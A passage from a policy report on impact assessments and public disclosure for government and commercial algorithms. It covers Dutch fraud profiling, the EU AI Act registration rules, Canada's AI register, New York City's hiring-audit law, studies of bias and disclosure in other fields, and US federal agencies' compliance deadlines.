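Some organisations write an assessment to justify a choice they have already made. For *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), a study for the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi requested the assessments behind fraud detection and risk profiling in the ten largest Dutch municipalities. Some municipalities had not done one, and others had written very thin ones. In some cases, enthusiasm for the technology seemed to have come before any public task. Breda ignored its data protection officer and kept searching for fraud in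 poor neighbourhoods, knowing that it had no legal basis to do so. Even a genuine assessment can be neglected after approval. Utrecht's audit office found in *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (Rekenkamer Utrecht, 2025) that city staff mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms.

A reviewer can look for several signs in the file:

- The contract is older than the assessment.
- The stated purpose describes the product ("to introduce risk scoring") and not a problem the agency has.
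- The only alternative is doing nothing.
- The benefits have figures, while the harms have adjectives.
- Every risk falls to "low" after mitigation, but no one is responsible for the measures.
- The agency has accepted the small objections and left the largest unanswered.

None of these proves bad faith. A rushed team could produce most of them, and Amsterdam showed the last one but still stopped. It helps to ask the official who signed off what finding would have led to a refusal, and then to check whether anyone looked for it.

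## What to publish and for whom

Suppose the welfare agency approves a six-month trial of its fraud software in one district. It now has an assessment of perhaps sixty pages, a reviewer's report and a signed decision record. Publishing all three online might still not tell a claimant why her payments have stopped.

### Four kinds of reader

A claimant whose payment has stopped may have only days to respond. She needs to know that software flagged her claim, which facts about her it used, what the investigator suspects, how to correct a mistake, and what she will live on until someone decides her case. Knowing that the system has a 10% error rate is little help to her, though her adviser might want that figure for an appeal.

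Journalists and researchers look for patterns across many people. They need the names of the supplier and the product so that they can find the same software in other towns, and they need numbers they can check. A statistician can't test a statement that the software flags group B "somewhat more often" unless the assessment also gives the number of honest people in each group and how many of them it flagged. They also need dates and version numbers, because the supplier may have replaced the model since the assessment.

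A regulator first needs to know that the system exists. It then needs the whole file, including anything the agency has redacted for other readers, and the name of someone who must answer questions.

Another council considering the same product wants to know how it performed on real claims, what conditions the agency set and how much the product cost. The agency was in the same position a year ago, and would have learned more from another agency's assessment than from the supplier's brochure.

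### Forms of disclosure

The *Public Webinars* run by the Open Government Partnership, an international network of governments and campaign groups, distinguish openness about a whole system from openness towards an individual it affects. Only the last form in this table provides openness towards an individual.

| Form | Example in current rules | Most useful to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
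| Full assessment | Canada's directive | Researchers, other buyers | Few affected people will read it |
| Summary | EU public bodies' summaries of their FRIAs | Journalists, welfare advisers | The agency chooses what to leave out |
| Register entry | Dutch, British and US federal lists | Anyone trying to find out which systems exist | It may contain little about effects |
| Notification to a regulator only | FRIAs by EU banks and insurers | The regulator | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone reads it |
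| Notice to the individual | Canadian and EU notices | The affected person | It reveals no pattern |

Canada comes closest to full publication. A department must release the results of its assessment, so anyone can read the immigration department's answers and the points for each. However, these did not help visa applicants understand their own cases. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites a count from Western University in Ontario that found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. This may not be the compliance rate, because the directive that requires assessments may not cover all 303.

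In the EU, a public body will have to enter a summary of the findings of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in a central database, along with a summary of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) if the law required one. Including the DPIA summary is a change, since organisations have usually kept DPIAs to themselves. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a good FRIA summary covers the findings, the mitigations and how to raise concerns, in plain language. A weak summary confirms that an assessment took place but gives little information about the risks.

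Anyone who wants the full FRIA can try a freedom of information request. ECNL suggests asking the deployer first, because the authorities that receive the results have confidentiality duties under the AI Act. If the deployer refuses, the requester can ask for partial access and then appeal. A journalist can request minutes and procurement papers at the same time, which may show whether the contract came before the assessment.

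Register entries are short enough for a government to publish hundreds of them. By February 2026, the Dutch national register listed more than 1,300 algorithms from 326 public bodies, according to the Open Government Partnership. The register also includes simpler tools that the EU database will not cover. Entry is voluntary, but the government intends to make it compulsory for algorithms with a significant impact. The register listed 500 impact assessments, of which 304 were DPIAs. Even if each assessment covered a different algorithm, about six in ten algorithms would have none on record.

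Records under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard begin with a short explanation for the public, followed by technical detail for specialists, which is a sensible way to serve both audiences with one document. In the United States, Vought's memorandum requires most federal agencies to list their AI uses every year and post a public version. These inventories vary in completeness, and agencies do not have to publish the impact assessments themselves.

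EU banks and insurers do not have to publish even a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) results they send to the national market surveillance authority. Freedom of information law generally covers only documents held by public authorities, so a customer could not use it to get the bank's own copy. Public scrutiny of a credit-scoring system therefore depends largely on what the bank chooses to disclose.

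Individuals have some rights under the EU Act. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the notice should include the system's purpose and the type of decision. People can also ask for an explanation, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A notice helps one person when she needs it, but a thousand claimants could each receive a correct notice without any learning that most of the others belong to group B.

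The welfare agency needs several of these forms and should connect them. If the letter to the claimant includes the system's register number, her adviser can look up the entry, open the summary and ask for the full assessment. Without that number, the adviser may not be able to tell which of the agency's systems the letter is about.

### The EU database

The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the official copy of the Act's list of database fields as amended in July 2026, lists what suppliers and public bodies must enter. The supplier of a high-risk system must give its own name, the product's trade name and purpose, a concise description of the system's data and "operating logic", the countries where it has offered the product, and the instructions for use. A public body that uses the system must add its own name, a link to the supplier's entry and the two summaries.

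The register will be useful to buyers as well as to campaigners. Before speaking to a salesperson, a council could read the product's instructions and see which other public bodies use it. The council must also check that the product has an entry, because a public body may not use a high-risk system that its supplier has not registered. Systems for critical infrastructure are an exception, because their suppliers register them nationally.

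It is unclear when registration must start. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* suggests that it has slipped to the second half of 2027. But the Digital Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in Section 5. Read literally, the law has required registration since 2 August 2026. A supplier could argue that there is nothing to register until December 2027, because the rules for deciding what is high-risk are in Section 1, which was postponed. Both readings are arguable, so a supplier with a product on sale should ask its national authority.

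### Systems that suppliers exempt

The most disputed entries are for systems on the Act's high-risk list that the supplier has declared not to be high-risk. The original Act required suppliers to register these too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop that duty. Suppliers would still have had to write down their reasons before sale and show them to an authority on request, but the public would have seen nothing.

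The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to removing the registration requirement in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They argued that a public entry lets people see the grounds for an exemption, helps deployers check a product before buying it, and puts the supplier's reputation at some risk if the grounds are poor. Without registration, suppliers would have had an incentive to claim the exemption uncritically. The Commission estimated that the change would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. EDRi added that an authority cannot easily request a supplier's reasons if it does not know that the supplier has claimed an exemption.

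The legislators kept registration but shortened the entry. A website that tracks the Act still shows the older wording of *Annex VIII*, including what they removed.

| Information about an exempted system | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name and contact details | Public | No entry | Public |
| Trade name and intended purpose | Public | No entry | Public |
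| Which exemption condition the supplier relies on | Public | No entry | Public |
| Short summary of the grounds for the exemption | Public | No entry | Removed |
| Countries where the supplier has offered the system | Public | No entry | Removed |
| Whether it is still on the market or in use | Public | No entry | Public |

According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but its requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Supporters of the shorter registration entry can point out that a supplier's summary of its reasons might have been boilerplate, and that authorities can still demand the full assessment.

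Readers can still check the remaining fields against each other. Suppose a supplier describes its product as "ranking benefit claimants by risk of fraud" and claims the exemption for preparatory tasks. A welfare adviser who knows that the exemption does not apply to profiling could report the contradiction to the authority. But she could not see how the supplier had justified the exemption, or whether the product was on sale in her country. Public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems but not of exempted ones, so their entries would not help her either.

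The savings from this change don't seem to justify the lost information. If abolishing the whole duty would have saved €100 per company, leaving out two fields must save less, and the supplier still has to write down its reasons. A buyer can recover some of that information by asking for the supplier's full assessment before signing the contract.

### Canada's first federal register

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, released in April 2026, Dipto Das and three colleagues at the University of Toronto examined all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. They counted the answers to standard questions, then coded the descriptions for what they revealed about the algorithm, the office around it and the judgement of the people using it.

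Government employees were the intended users of 86.3% of the systems, but systems used by employees can also affect other people. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a traveller could not learn from it whether an officer may ignore a flag or must search her bags.

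The researchers also found that many entries promised faster work or smaller backlogs, but few explained how staff learn to use a system, recognise its mistakes or check its output. About 24% of entries did not specify data practices. Some openly described a pilot or an experiment, while others did not mention uncertainty. One system verifies identity documents automatically "when certain criteria are met", but its entry does not discuss blurred images or new kinds of forgery.

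Few entries included completed impact assessments. Chinook, a tool that immigration staff use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name. The researchers could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it under a different name.

The study examined the register's entries rather than the systems themselves, so a department whose entry omits training may still train its staff very well. The coding also involved interpretation, and the team did not measure how consistently different people would code the same entry. Still, the study is good evidence of what a member of the public can learn from the register. The main fields it describes cover things like capabilities, data sources, vendors and results, so an official could fill them in conscientiously and never mention the people affected. Four more fields would help: who is affected, what staff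 do with the output, what mistakes they have found, and where to read the assessment.

### Reasons for withholding information

Suppliers worry that competitors will copy their trade secrets. This can justify withholding source code, model weights or an unusual method, but not the length of a suspension, the number of people flagged or the error rates that the agency measured itself. The agency can black out the design details, show them to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and publish its own results. The contract should give it the right to do this. The agency should also put a reason beside each redaction, since ECNL treats broad claims of confidentiality, with no redacted version or proper summary, as a sign of a weak assessment.

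*Security* is a good reason to hide access rules and known software faults, but few pages of an impact assessment contain either. In the EU, entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Even there, deployers do not enter a summary of their FRIA. This protects investigations, but it hides routine tools as well as sensitive ones, in fields where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. Where the law leaves a choice, it is better to withhold the sensitive paragraph and publish the rest, including the fact that the system exists.

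Privacy problems can arise even in a table with no names. Suppose the agency reports 47 suspensions in a village, 44 of them among people without a disability, and leaves out the figure for disabled people because it is small. Anyone can work out that the missing figure is three, and the neighbours may well know who those three people are. The agency would have to hide a second figure or report results for the whole district. It should also get permission before it uses a story that a claimant told at a workshop, and change any details that would identify her.

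Agencies worry most about *gaming* when software looks for fraud. If the agency revealed that three changes of employer in a year triggered a check, a dishonest claimant might report only two. The agency can instead publish the kinds of facts the software uses and withhold their weights and the score that triggers a check. The regulator and the independent reviewer should see the weights and the score. An honest claimant cannot correct a wrong fact if she does not know it counted against her, so her notice should list the facts used in her case.

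Random checks make gaming the score less worthwhile. If the agency checked 1% of unflagged claims each month, someone who had learned to avoid being flagged would still have about an 11% chance of being checked within a year. With 100,000 claimants, this would add about 950 checks a month, so the agency might choose a smaller sample.

### Whether publication makes authors less candid

Officials who expect the public to read an assessment may leave out their doubts. They might replace "We have no idea how this treats tenants in arrears" with "some uncertainty remains", which gives a colleague nothing to act on. Marlena Wisniak of ECNL warned at an Open Government Partnership webinar that people can word an assessment in a way that obscures bad effects, and so lend legitimacy to a harmful system.

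Keeping the assessment secret would not necessarily make it honest. Officials also soften what their own managers will read, and a court case or an information request can bring out private notes years later. The agency can reduce this softening by letting the team argue in drafts, then publishing what it found, what it does not know and what it decided. The published summary may still be more favourable than the internal assessment, so the independent reviewer can read both and state publicly whether the summary leaves out any serious harm or unanswered objection.

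### A public summary for the benefits software

The summary below assumes that the agency has repeated its test at the stricter cut-off it plans to use, which flags only the top 5% of scores. The figures are invented, and a real summary would name the two groups.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are we doing? | From 1 March to 31 August 2027 we are trying out software that helps us choose which housing benefit claims to check in North district. We expect it to score about 6,000 claims and pick out about 300. |
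| Can the software stop my payments? | No. Only an investigator can do that, and they must speak to you first. |
| What information does it use? | Your earnings, jobs, recent addresses and past claims. |
| How often is it wrong? | We tested it on 10,000 old claims. It picked out 500, and in 260 of those the person had done nothing wrong. Our usual checks picked out 600, and 360 of those people had done nothing wrong. Both methods found 240 wrongful claims. |
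| Does it treat everyone equally? | No. It wrongly picked out 85 of 1,900 honest people in group B (4.5%) and 175 of 7,600 in group A (2.3%). We will stop the trial if this gap grows to more than three percentage points. |
| What could happen to me? | We could suspend your benefit by mistake. We expect this to happen to about nine people. We will keep paying the part that covers your rent, and the suspension will end after ten days unless a manager renews it. |
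| What don't we know? | Our independent reviewer objected that the test included very few tenants in arrears. We will not use the software on their claims during the trial. |
| What have we kept back? | How much each fact counts, and the score that leads to a check, because this could help people hide fraud. Our regulator and our reviewer have seen both. |
| What can I do if you pick out my claim? | Call the number on your letter. You can ask which facts the software used, correct any that are wrong, and appeal. We can give you an interpreter and the names of free advisers. |
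| Who decided this, and what happens next? | A. Marsh, head of benefits, approved the trial on 15 January 2027. We will publish the results by 31 October 2027, even if we stop early. |

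## Whether compulsory disclosure works

Transparency is "merely a means" to accountability, according to Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido's *State of the Evidence* (2023), a review of research on the subject. A law that makes organisations publish facts about their AI systems relies on a chain of five events:

1. The organisation complies.
2. What it publishes is informative.
3. Someone reads it.
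4. That reader can do something about it.
5. The organisation changes what it does.

If each of the five events happened in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all five would happen in only 17%. In practice they affect one another, because an organisation that expects a powerful reader has a reason to write more carefully. Disclosure can also work without all five, because people who have to measure a problem and write it down may fix it before anyone outside sees the result.

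### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a covered tool only if it was audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

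The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The employer posts a summary on its website. Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool once it has published the ratios, even if they fall below the American warning level of 0.80. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to audit, publish or notify (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

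For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents in the autumn of 2023. They searched as keen applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its pages on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

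The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. For these reasons, the study does not support the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

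An employer with no notice on its website may therefore have done nothing wrong. It might not use such a tool, or might give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It might email its notices, which the students could not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. But it might also never have heard of the law, or have seen its audit results and decided to hide them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but cannot confirm that it broke the law.

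The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 audits would mean a rate of 90% if 20 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers wrote to the employers for more information, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

### What job seekers could learn from the audits

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, because some shared one from the same supplier. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.80. Either nearly all the tools were fair by this measure, or employers with bad results had kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low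 ratios before the students began looking.

Employers, at least those whose tools most need attention, risk more under the law by publishing their results than by staying silent. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. One violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 in city fines, and a federal lawsuit could cost far more.

The reports also left out about 20% of the ratios, because the city lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures from small samples. But most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups, so the reports contain the least information about some of the people employers seldom hire.

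Few job seekers would get as far as reading an impact ratio. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. The reports they found never explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer only has to provide one if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Applicants also can't compare the automated tool with human recruiters, because nobody publishes impact ratios for human recruiters.

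There is a little evidence of change inside companies. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether applicants there benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the software may have been more or less biased than it was. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers pause to measure and discuss what their software does.

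### Enforcement up to December 2026

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

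The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence, their methods and where employers posted the results. The difference shows how much the number of problems found depends on who does the checking. Neither count shows how many employers in the city break the law. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 were known to have published audits, so the sample left out every employer that published nothing.

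The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. That is a weak defence when most complaints never reach it. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

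The department's approach has become tougher in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, reports that Sam Levine, the new commissioner, has more staff, more money and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither shows that compliance has improved. The quickest way to find out would be to repeat the students' search and have the department use its powers to ask employers that disclosed nothing which tools they use.

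### What an average can hide

Even an honest audit that everybody reads can miss discrimination if it combines data from too many jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

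Across all the applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above 0.80. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough data on Black applicants, and about 82 of those (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Without the correction, the share would be 17.6%.

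Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. This disparity occurred even though the company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

A small example shows how the average hides this. Suppose a warehouse job and an analyst job each attract 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. The software recommends half the white applicants for each job, but 60% of the Black applicants for the warehouse job and 35% of those for the analyst job. Overall, it recommends 50% of white and 47.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95. For the analyst job alone, the ratio is 0.70, and the higher warehouse rate doesn't help Black applicants who want to be analysts.

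New York's guidance does not deal with this distinction. Its worked example appears to merge data from several employers, so a supplier with results like these could publish an average that looks fine and still comply fully. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, which would take little extra work when the supplier already has the data.

They also found a harm that no single employer's audit could reveal. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than expected if the decisions were independent. One supplier can shut someone out of many jobs while each employer sees only its own rejection.

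The study has limits. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups it examined, and the researchers did not know whom employers hired. Other suppliers' software may behave differently. Adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

### Face analysis products that researchers named

Disclosure has a better record when outsiders do the measuring. In 2017, the Gender Shades project tested how software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female, and it published the results under the companies' names in 2018. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated it in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

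| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The improvements are large, and Amazon's error rate in 2018 was close to the rates of the worst companies a year earlier, which counts against industry-wide progress as the explanation. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their software may have been improving too, from a worse start. The three named companies are also a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Those companies knew how the test worked, so they could have concentrated on the weaknesses it measured while improving less on other tasks.

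The products in this case are no longer current, but it is still one of the few before-and-after measurements of the effect of public scrutiny on AI. It is not evidence for compulsory disclosure, because no law required publication. The researchers chose the test, ran it themselves and reduced the result to a number that a journalist could print beside a company's name. A law that lets companies choose their auditor and hide the result on page 19 has none of these advantages.

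### Evidence from other fields

We have little strong evidence of what environmental impact assessment has achieved in the United States, because the law requiring it applied to all federal agencies at once and left no similar group for comparison. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, argued that assessments changed decisions when agencies employed their own environmental specialists and outsiders could take them to court. The book carefully explains how the law could work but does not measure how often it did. Ralf Buckley's *How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?* (1991) checked Australian forecasts that were precise enough to test and found them 44% accurate on average, and less accurate when the damage turned out worse than expected.

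American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals for publication since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by almost half in about a decade. Some of that fall was probably a change in reporting rather than a reduction in releases. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the monitor readings.

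Restaurant hygiene grades used to be the favourite example of successful compulsory disclosure. Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades from 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), showed that Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak just before the grades came in, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The 20% figure is therefore not good evidence for AI disclosure.

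Disclosure rules for drinking water provide better evidence. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers annual reports on water quality, but only the larger suppliers had to post them to every household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead's *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Having to post the reports reduced suppliers' violations of water standards by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Larger suppliers may differ from smaller ones in other ways, but the comparison over time accounts for much of this. The reports also told customers whether their supplier had broken a binding limit, which disclosures under Local Law 144 cannot do because the law sets no such limit.

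The strongest study tested a change in how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), ran a randomised experiment with 473 of these factories. For some, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

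### Which conditions carry over to AI

The successful cases had features that AI disclosure rules often lack.

| Condition | Where it held | Hiring tools in New York | The welfare agency's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding limit behind the figure | Drinking water, factory pollution | None in Local Law 144 | Only if a regulator or the agency sets one |
| A measurer whom the organisation did not choose | Gujarat, face analysis | The employer hires the auditor | Possible, if someone else appoints the reviewer |
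| Information that reaches people without a search | Water reports by post | Often deep in a website | The letter about a suspension |
| A measure that is hard to improve on paper alone | Repeat tests of pollution | Depends on which jobs the auditor combines | Depends on finding out who was honest |

Of the ways disclosure can work, consumer choice applies least well to AI systems. A diner can walk past a restaurant with a poor grade, but a job applicant who avoids a biased hiring tool may have to give up the job, and a benefit claimant has no other agency to go to. Water customers usually could not change supplier either, yet disclosure still had an effect. Their suppliers may have feared complaints, politicians or regulators more than lost sales.

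A yearly audit may also describe a model that the supplier has since replaced. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that Local Law 144's rules leave much of the method to auditors, including what access to the system they need and what evidence to collect. Two competent auditors could publish different figures for the same tool, so a reader comparing audits of different tools would struggle to tell whether the tools or the methods differed.

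### Documenting, publishing and checking

Much of the disagreement about disclosure comes from not distinguishing between writing an assessment for internal use, publishing it, and having someone independent check it. The evidence for each is different.

The case for internal documentation rests mainly on what people say about their own work. Employers say they reconsidered their tools, officials say registers made them reflect, and Taylor described specialists gaining influence inside agencies. These accounts are plausible, and changes made privately would be hard for researchers to detect. But people who spent weeks on an assessment may overrate its influence, and none of this evidence includes a comparison group.

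Publication has produced better measurements but mixed results. The water study is encouraging, but a re-examination did not support the restaurant result. With AI, disclosure most often fails at an early stage, because organisations publish too little for anyone to judge. More than half of the supplier FactSheets contained no performance results, and few entries in Canada's register explained how staff check a system's output. When publicity has worked, someone has usually turned the information into a story, as *The Guardian* did with San José's cameras.

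Independent checking has the best evidence, mostly from the Gujarat experiment. It is also supported by the Comptroller's finding of 17 potential violations where the city had found one. It matters who chooses and pays the checker, and whether anyone repeats the checker's work. A legislature that can fund only one improvement to a disclosure rule should probably fund these arrangements before lengthening the form.

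### Requiring disclosure before the evidence is in

Supporters of compulsory disclosure can accept nearly all of this and still want the rule. Nobody knows which of the thousands of tools in use do serious harm, and a legislature that bans the wrong ones will deprive people of something useful. A duty to publish is easier to reverse than a ban, and it can supply the facts needed for a better law. Local Law 144 made it possible for researchers to collect 386 impact ratios from public websites and gave the Comptroller audits to check. It also gave auditors a reason to develop their methods.

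This argument holds only if someone can learn from what organisations publish. New York has no central collection of audits, so nobody can easily track the ratios from year to year, and any trend is hard to interpret because the number of covered employers is unknown. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover every tool that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however the employer uses it, and require reports in one format in one place. Without such changes, the city could still be unable to tell in ten years whether the law reduces discrimination.

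Critics fear that disclosure takes the place of stronger rules. A politician who has voted for transparency can claim to have dealt with the problem, and a supplier can advertise a tool as audited when the audit found it biased. Connecticut's new law on employment tools, which takes effect in October 2027, gives this fear some support. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the law requires written notice but no bias audit. Legislators also dropped earlier provisions that would have required notice of the core reasons for a decision against someone and of a right to opt out of having their data processed.

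It is hard to know whether disclosure displaced stronger provisions there, since they might have failed anyway and left no law at all. Legislators can combine disclosure with a prohibition, as Illinois has. Since January 2026, its amended Human Rights Act has prohibited AI with discriminatory effects in employment and required employers to tell employees when they use AI, though the state has postponed the detailed rules on notice. A prohibition is hard to enforce because someone must discover the discrimination before a court can stop it, and applicants see only the decisions on their own applications.

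A minimum impact ratio would make New York's audits matter more. Wright and colleagues suggest one, though they concede that any fixed number would be arbitrary and blunt. The minimum would have to apply to each position separately, or a supplier could meet it by averaging the results for the analyst job with those for the warehouse job. It would also give employers more reason to hide bad results, unless the city checked those that published nothing.

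The displacement argument is strongest against open-ended disclosure rules, which can stay weak for years because nobody has to reconsider them. Legislators could write the next step into the law. For instance, they could require three years of audits in a standard format, with the results published by an independent body, and then require employers to justify or stop using any tool below a set ratio. Employers would know from the start what the figures were for, and legislators who wanted to abandon the limit would have to vote against it in public.

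## Difficulties in public bodies

Governments have trouble following even the assessment rules they write for themselves. Vought's memorandum gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices, including an impact assessment, to each high-impact use of AI or end that use. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the think tank Brookings, counts 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, about 12% of all the uses listed. The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A safeguard may exist even where the field is blank, but outsiders have no way to check.

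### The deadline of 3 April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most high-impact uses, filled in nine fields on safeguards for each of the 90 in operation, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to the pre-launch stage, where the requirements do not apply.

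| Agency | What it did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details, and paused or ended any use that did not comply | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | Told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Its inventory still showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use | No information about appeals for the other two |
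| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one high-impact use in operation did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two Copilot office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | It did not answer FedScoop's questions |

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not reply. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days because of a funding lapse. The shutdown is a better reason for a late web page than for a missing safeguard, because agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

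Hardly any agency used a waiver. FedScoop describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Waivers are probably rare because reclassifying a system, or calling it a pilot again, takes less work than justifying a waiver and renewing it every year.

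Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update listed more than 50 high-impact uses and filled in most of the missing information. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July. The department did not respond to FedScoop.

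It also retired two high-impact tools belonging to its immigration enforcement agency, ICE. One had scored people since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending, and the other screened job applicants' CVs. The deadline may or may not have prompted these retirements.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

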